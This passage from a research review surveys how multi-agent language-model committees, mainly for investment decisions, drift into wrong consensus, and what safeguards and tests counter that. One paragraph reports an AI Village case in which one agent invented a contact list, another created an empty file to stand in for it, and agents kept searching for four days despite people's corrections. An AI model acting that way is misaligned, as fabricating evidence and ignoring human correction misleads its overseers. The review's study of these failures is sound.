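which means a value of 83, and should buy anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

| | Professionals | Models | Models told how to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd whatever their signal | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Following the crowd would have paid more | 40% | 37% | 82% |

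The models' independence was partly a mistake. Following the crowd would have been more profitable in over a third of their decisions, but they never did. When given instructions on how to maximise profit, they followed the crowd in almost half of their decisions, and their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A fund that tunes its agents for profit could remove the independence that Hansen and Lee observed.

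These results conflict less with the committee studies than they seem to. The trading agents had a private signal, knew exactly how accurate it was, and saw other agents' trades but not their reasons. Okawa's agents had no private information and were prompted to use each other's opinions. Text in a prompt can also sway models on financial questions. In Fin-Bias, a study described by Ren and colleagues, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Ren and colleagues add that nobody has tested which tendency dominates in live markets.

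Agents may also make the same trades without copying each other. In the simulated markets of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language-model agents generally kept prices close to the asset's underlying value and produced weaker bubbles than people do, but their final portfolio values clustered more tightly than people's. If many funds used the same model, their agents could all sell at once just because they reason alike. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave this risk out of their experiment.

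### Deference, speaking order and confidence

None of these experiments shows a group buying an investment that every agent would have refused alone, as happens in the constructed case. Zhao and colleagues came close to testing for this by building separate portfolios from the recommendations of two of their three agents, but they used the portfolios to compare returns, not to find stocks that the agents would have rejected alone. Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, which included choices between investments, are better evidence that groups fail to combine what their members know.

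These experiments haven't tested whether agents defer to one another's roles. Ang and colleagues' system has a chief investment officer and a chief risk officer, and FinCom has a supervisor. When the Stanford agent that studied price patterns gave way to the one that studied the economy, it may have deferred to the other agent's role, or it may have found an argument about causes more convincing than one about patterns. To find out which, researchers would have to change only the role's title, much as Ma and colleagues varied who reported the payment outage. Speaking order needs a similar test, since FinCom's agents speak in turn but its developers didn't report results for different orders.

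Some evidence suggests that trading agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to their performance. Ren and colleagues report that it didn't track results in Alpha Arena, and another study found every model overconfident on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. None of the committee experiments tests how an agent's stated confidence affects the other members. The Stanford agents attached confidence ratings to their claims and criticisms, but the researchers didn't vary the ratings to see whether higher ones were more persuasive.

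Zhao and colleagues plan to explore investing more in stocks that a model recommends more confidently. This could put the most money into the stocks that the model is most overconfident about, unless someone first checks its confidence ratings against its past results.

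## Safeguards and what they cost

Agents can reach a wrong consensus by two routes, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), guidance that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, calls these routes structural and dynamic. On the structural route, agents make the same mistake before they communicate because they share a model, training or prompts. On the dynamic route, agents disagree at first, then drift towards whatever most of them seem to think.

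Reid and colleagues recommend using different models and prompts to counter shared mistakes, and blind voting, a varied speaking order and a shorter shared history to counter drift. They also suggest adding a devil's advocate, condensing the discussion so that repeated answers stand out less, and prompting each agent to reconsider its position. They give no figures for how well each control works. Other researchers have measured some of these controls, mostly with small models, and found that a few had very little effect.

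### Before the discussion

The easiest safeguard is to have every agent write its answer before reading any other, which prevents anchoring on the first opinion. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that when one agent drafted an answer first, the others often polished the draft without proposing their own ideas. They compared this usual procedure with four alternatives, using three copies of Llama 3 8B and yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

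| Procedure | Similarity of final answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| Separate first drafts | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Separate drafts, then agents see only the previous round's solutions | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Ordinary discussion, agents told to be critical | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Agents share reasons but not answers | 0.916 | 51.9% |

Separate drafts helped, and restricting what agents saw afterwards helped more. The paper reports a gain of 3.3 points from separate drafts, although its averages differ by 4.5. Sharing only the reasons, without the answers, made the agents more alike and less accurate, which fits Batra and colleagues' finding that reasons sway agents more than conclusions do. All of these scores are low for questions that random guessing would get right half the time, so the gains may be different for stronger models.

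Having agents draft answers before seeing each other's adds almost no work or delay, because each agent has to write an answer anyway and they can all write at once. Separate drafts can't help when the agents share a mistake, or in a hidden profile, where no agent alone has the information needed to find the right answer.

Using models from different families addresses shared mistakes. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, compared debates among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with debates among Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With the mixed group, accuracy rose from 53% to 87% on 30 competition mathematics problems and from 74% to 82% on graduate-level science. Giving the copies different personas raised it only to 60% and 76%. But the comparison doesn't separate diversity from ability, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 may be better at these problems than Sonnet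 4.5.

Diversity can also bring in weaker members. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, two others are each right with probability *q*, and all three err independently. The majority is then right with probability

1.6*q* − 0.6*q*²,

which is above 80% only if *q* is above two thirds. Two partners that are right 55% of the time would drag the group down to 70%. If the partners always gave the same answer, they would decide every vote, so they would have to be right more than 80% of the time. Hu's mixed groups, which did worse than their best member, show that this is a practical problem.

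Mixing agents from different companies does not reliably stop an error from spreading either. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

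A third preparation is to collect the facts from each agent before anyone recommends anything. This targets unused information and has the largest measured effect of any safeguard here. Forced disclosure raised accuracy on Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks from under 20% to over 90%. Asking agents to share what they knew worked much less well, so a program should collect the facts through a form that every agent must fill in. In the constructed investment decision, every agent would then have seen D's supplier contracts before A said "buy".

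Sharing facts gives every agent more text to read and spreads false facts to the whole group as quickly as true ones. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend recording where each shared item came from and whether anyone has verified it. Such a label would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a real list. The group still has to decide how far to trust a fact that only one agent can vouch for, which is the trade-off between scepticism and openness in Anthropic's experiments.

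### During the discussion

To reduce deference, an operator can strip names, titles and model names from the agents' messages. In Tang and Lin's tests, this would have helped GPT-4o mini but hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hiding identities also hides real expertise, so replacing a title with a measured track record is better than just removing it.

Hiding stated confidence stops bold claims from carrying extra weight. The alternative is to correct the confidence scores before using them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why the correction matters in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*. They tested groups of seven agents, six of them faulty, and a program chose the answer with the highest average stated confidence. When all the agents could read each other's output, the groups got nine of ten mathematics questions right but only three of ten safety judgments. In a pilot without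 confidence weighting, similar groups got eight of the ten safety judgments right.

These figures are rough because each task had only ten questions. The same groups got every question right when confidence was read from the models' internal activations by a program that had learned from examples which patterns went with right answers. This agrees with Elahi and colleagues' result that confidence is most useful to a program that has checked it against past accuracy. Both methods need a set of past questions with known answers, and Zheng and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's activations.

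Cutting some of the links between agents limits how much a wrong majority can influence the others. The most promising version is DEAR, which Wu and colleagues tested on three copies of the small model Qwen3-8B with different personas. After each round, a separate program measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasons are. It then sets which answers each agent will read next and how random each reply should be. The researchers trained this program by rewarding it when the group's final answer was right, and left the language models unchanged.

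They counted how often correct minorities yielded to incorrect majorities and how often incorrect minorities adopted a correct majority's answer. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary debate, then the figure for DEAR.

| Test | Right minorities that yielded | Wrong minorities corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% | 93.5% → 94.0% |
| Harder mathematics | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 76.3% → 85.0% |
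| School science | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| Common misconceptions | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 80.8% |

The drop from 43.3% to 12.5% barely changed accuracy, because wrong majorities were rare on that test. A simple vote was right on 93% of the 400 questions. That leaves about 28 where the majority could have been wrong, and only some of those had a minority with the right answer, so both percentages are based on few cases. The gains in accuracy on the harder mathematics and the misconceptions matter more.

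A safeguard can reduce harmful flips and still lower accuracy. CortexDebate, an earlier method that uses the agents' confidence to decide who reads whom, cut harmful flips on the harder mathematics from 51.4% to 23.3%. But corrections also fell, from 73.9% to 59.6%, and accuracy dropped from 76.3% to 69.3%. An operator who tracked only harmful flips would have missed both losses.

Across four sets of mathematics questions, ordinary debate used about seven times as much text as a majority vote for nearly the same accuracy (65.3% against 65.2%). DEAR used 2.4 times as much text as the vote and scored 72.3%. Training DEAR requires questions with known answers and takes four or five hours on one graphics card. When it was trained on one kind of question and used on another, it kept most of its advantage over ordinary debate in mathematics and about a third to two thirds of it on the other questions.

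An appointed dissenter is meant to break up unanimity. Hu's tests give some reason to expect this to work, since a divided panel caused far fewer harmful flips than a unanimous wrong one. But dissent on instruction can make answers more varied without improving them much. In Kaesberg and colleagues' comparison, telling agents to be critical made their final answers as varied as restricting what they saw did, yet it raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the restriction.

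A dissenter can also talk a group out of a right answer. Suppose a dissenter overturns 30% of wrong majorities and 5% of right ones on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rises by 2 points if the majority is right 80% of the time (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5), but falls by 1.5 points if it is right 90% of the time.

Asking for objections after the group has decided doesn't seem to help much either. Kaesberg and colleagues invited agents to challenge finished answers, and the agents challenged 75% of the wrong answers the researchers had planted. But when they replaced the group's own answers, the new answers were no better on knowledge questions and made the result worse in about 3% of cases on reasoning questions. Agents that had seen the discussion behind an answer challenged it less often, by 60% on the yes-or-no questions. A reviewer should therefore probably see the answer and the evidence before it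 sees the debate.

The last safeguard at this stage is to let an agent change its answer only if it can name a fact or an error that it hadn't considered. This should block conformity while still allowing correction. FinCom's "disagree or commit" rule comes closest to this, but it requires new support even from agents that agree, and its results are mixed. Nobody seems to have measured whether such a rule reduces harmful changes of answer. A model can also invent a reason as easily as it can conform, so a person or another system has to check that the fact is new and true.

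### Voting, consensus and deadlock

A secret ballot after the discussion would have revealed the hidden disagreement among Harvey's executives at Ozyx, but it doesn't help when agents have changed their minds. Most of the models in Mansuri and colleagues' test had no hidden disagreement. A ballot before the discussion is more useful, and agents that first answer separately have already cast one. If the two ballots differ, the operator knows that the discussion changed the decision and can ask what new fact justified the change.

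The choice between voting and required consensus matters less for yes-or-no decisions than Kaesberg and colleagues' headline figures suggest. Voting's lead on reasoning tasks came from murder mysteries and reading comprehension, while on the yes-or-no questions voting averaged 58.6% and consensus 58.4%. Consensus suits cautious decisions in one respect, because it was better at recognising when a text did not contain the answer, and stricter consensus rules were better still.

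Small differences between the rules' scores mean little. With three agents, "more than half" and "more than 66%" both require two to agree, yet their scores on the yes-or-no questions differ by 3.5 points. Consensus also finished sooner, after an average of 1.4 rounds against 3.4 for voting, but mainly because the researchers made the voting agents talk for three rounds first. Longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy, while adding agents slightly raised it, so an operator with money to spend would do better to add agents before adding rounds.

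Every measure that makes agents harder to sway also makes agreement harder. Yan and colleagues' observers, for example, prevented correct majorities as well as incorrect ones. If five agents each independently support a good investment 80% of the time, all five support it in only 33% of cases (0.8⁵). With ten agents, all of them support it in 11%.

Agents that are too agreeable can cause deadlock, just as stubborn ones can. Kaesberg and colleagues' approval votes often ended without a decision for this reason. Making each agent name one answer solves that problem, and voting after a fixed number of rounds means that stubborn agents never have to agree. There will still be an occasional tie, so the operator has to choose a default in advance. A fund can safely treat a tie as a refusal, but when a group is deciding whether to shut down a faulty machine, doing nothing may be the more dangerous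 choice.

### Overturning the majority

Even a well-run vote will sometimes reject the right answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions separately and then debate for two rounds. The agents ended with a 2-to-1 split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, or about one in four. Always siding with the lone agent would therefore usually give the wrong answer, but a rule that identified when that agent was right could raise accuracy from 74.3% to as much as 84.3%.

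Their rule uses 22 features of each debate. Some describe behaviour, such as how often agents changed position, whether the minority held firm and how much support each side's reasoning received. Others are GPT-4o's ratings of how well each side argued. A model based on decision trees, trained on past debates, uses these features to estimate the probability that the minority is right. The rule overturns the vote only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

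| Method | Right overturns | Wrong overturns | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and rules | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The researchers blame the judge's failure on blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters, but the numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o overturned votes too readily. It was right in 43% of the 164 votes it overturned, well above the 26% that random overturning would achieve. The program, by contrast, had a threshold that the researchers had tuned to prevent it from overturning too many votes. A judge instructed to intervene only when nearly certain might have done better.

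The gain of 1.71 points is probably too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they scored. A single threshold for all the questions gave at most 1.08 points. Some sets were also very small, and one had only 33 split votes. The rule can choose only between the two answers the agents gave, so no rule of this kind can help on the about 275 questions where no agent ended with the right answer. Those errors outnumber the 175 that the rule targets.

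### Referring doubtful cases to a person

When agreement isn't reliable enough, the system can decline to act and pass the case to a person. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called conformal social choice. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns rough confidence scores into a guarantee.

1. Three agents debate, and each states a probability for every option. A program averages these probabilities.
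2. The program does the same for past questions with known answers. For each one it records a score, which is 1 minus the average probability that the agents gave the right answer. A high score means that they gave it little weight.
3. The operator chooses a tolerated miss rate α, such as 5%. With *n* past questions, the program sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off *c*.
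4. For a new question, the program keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *c*. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none does, a person reviews the case from scratch.

Suppose a fund has 99 past decisions and tolerates a miss rate of 5%. The cut-off is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. It would buy on its own if the probabilities were 85% for buying and 15% for refusing, but refer the case to a person if they were 75% and 25%.

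The remaining options are guaranteed to include the right answer at least 95% of the time if the new case comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, but inaccurate probabilities leave more options and send more cases to people.

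This reasoning depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that if old and new cases were shuffled together, no one could tell which were which. A market crash, a new type of investment or a change of model can break this assumption. The guarantee also holds only for a round that the operator fixes in advance, not if the system stops at the first round that leaves a single option. It is an average over all cases, so fewer than 95% of the decisions the system makes on its own may be right. On a yes-or-no question, a system could meet the guarantee by keeping both options, which always include the right answer, and referring every case.

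Wang and colleagues tested the method with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B on 4,158 difficult questions with up to ten options. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and in 24% of those cases they ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer. The method flags a unanimous answer by keeping more than one option. The table shows how often it did this after the last round.

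| Subject | Unanimous wrong answers | Share flagged | Unanimous right answers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% |
| Health | 67 | 88.1% | 335 | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 375 | 41.1% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 570 | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 586 | 81.9% | 3,434 | 31.9% |

Overall, about 39% of unanimous answers would go to a person, and the error rate among the rest would fall from 14.6% to 4.3%. The flags separate wrong answers from right ones well in physics, but in law the method flags nearly everything, so a flag is almost no help in telling whether an answer is wrong. When the system could act at the first round that left one option, it settled only 6.2% of the law questions by itself. It got 90% of the ones it settled before the last round right, 22 points better than acting on agreement,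 but that figure comes from only about 30 questions.

A much simpler rule, to act only when the leading option had an average probability of at least 95%, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a short list of options for the person to consider, which is useful when there are ten options but not when the choice is between buying and refusing. To use conformal prediction, the operator needs 12 model calls per question, several hundred past cases with known answers in each subject, and enough people to review whatever the system refers.

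### Testing a group before relying on it

Safeguards interact with the model, the prompts and the task, so an operator has to test its own system. The earlier guidance by Reid and colleagues, from 2025, describes how to look for conformity and shared blind spots. Combined with the controls from the experiments on debate, it suggests the following procedure:

1. Run each agent alone on the same cases to measure both solo baselines. Ask it to reconsider as many times as the debate has rounds.
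2. In the group, record every agent's first answer before it reads anything from the others. Then record each revision together with the messages the agent had seen.
3. Count harmful flips as a share of right answers, and corrections as a share of wrong ones.
4. Count the cases in which all the agents agree on a wrong answer, before and after discussion.
5. Repeat the discussion with the same messages but different titles, for example by attributing a vice-president's report to an intern. Vary the speaking order and the number of rounds in the same way.
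6. Plant a wrong answer and vary how many agents support it, to find out how large a majority it takes to sway the others.

A hypothetical example shows why unanimous errors should be counted separately. A fund has three agents judge 100 past investments, and 210 of their 300 first answers are right. Discussion turns 21 of the right answers wrong (10%) and 27 of the wrong answers right (30%), so accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. But the number of investments on which all three agents are wrong rises from 8 to 19. If the fund acts without review whenever its agents are unanimous, discussion more than doubles its unreviewed mistakes.

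The transcripts can help explain such a result. Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether agents examine each other's evidence or merely elaborate on it, and whether anyone answers a minority's objection. They also suggest comparing how often an agent criticises a proposal alone and in a group. To find shared blind spots, they recommend giving every agent the same cases, including kinds unlikely to be in its training data. If all the agents confidently miss the same new type of fraud, adding another copy won't help the group catch it.

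Reid and colleagues advise moving in stages from simulation to an isolated test with realistic data, then to a small pilot and finally to monitored use. Results from any stage can be misleading. For example, people usually supervise a pilot more closely than the finished system, which may hide problems that appear under lighter supervision. For simulations, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor, whose size is a matter of judgement. With a factor of 3, an observed rate of 2% would mean planning for 6%.

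To be 95% confident that a group of agents fails less than 1% of the time, an operator needs 299 independent test runs without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). The operator has to restart the count after rewording a prompt or adding a tool, because either change in effect creates a different agent.
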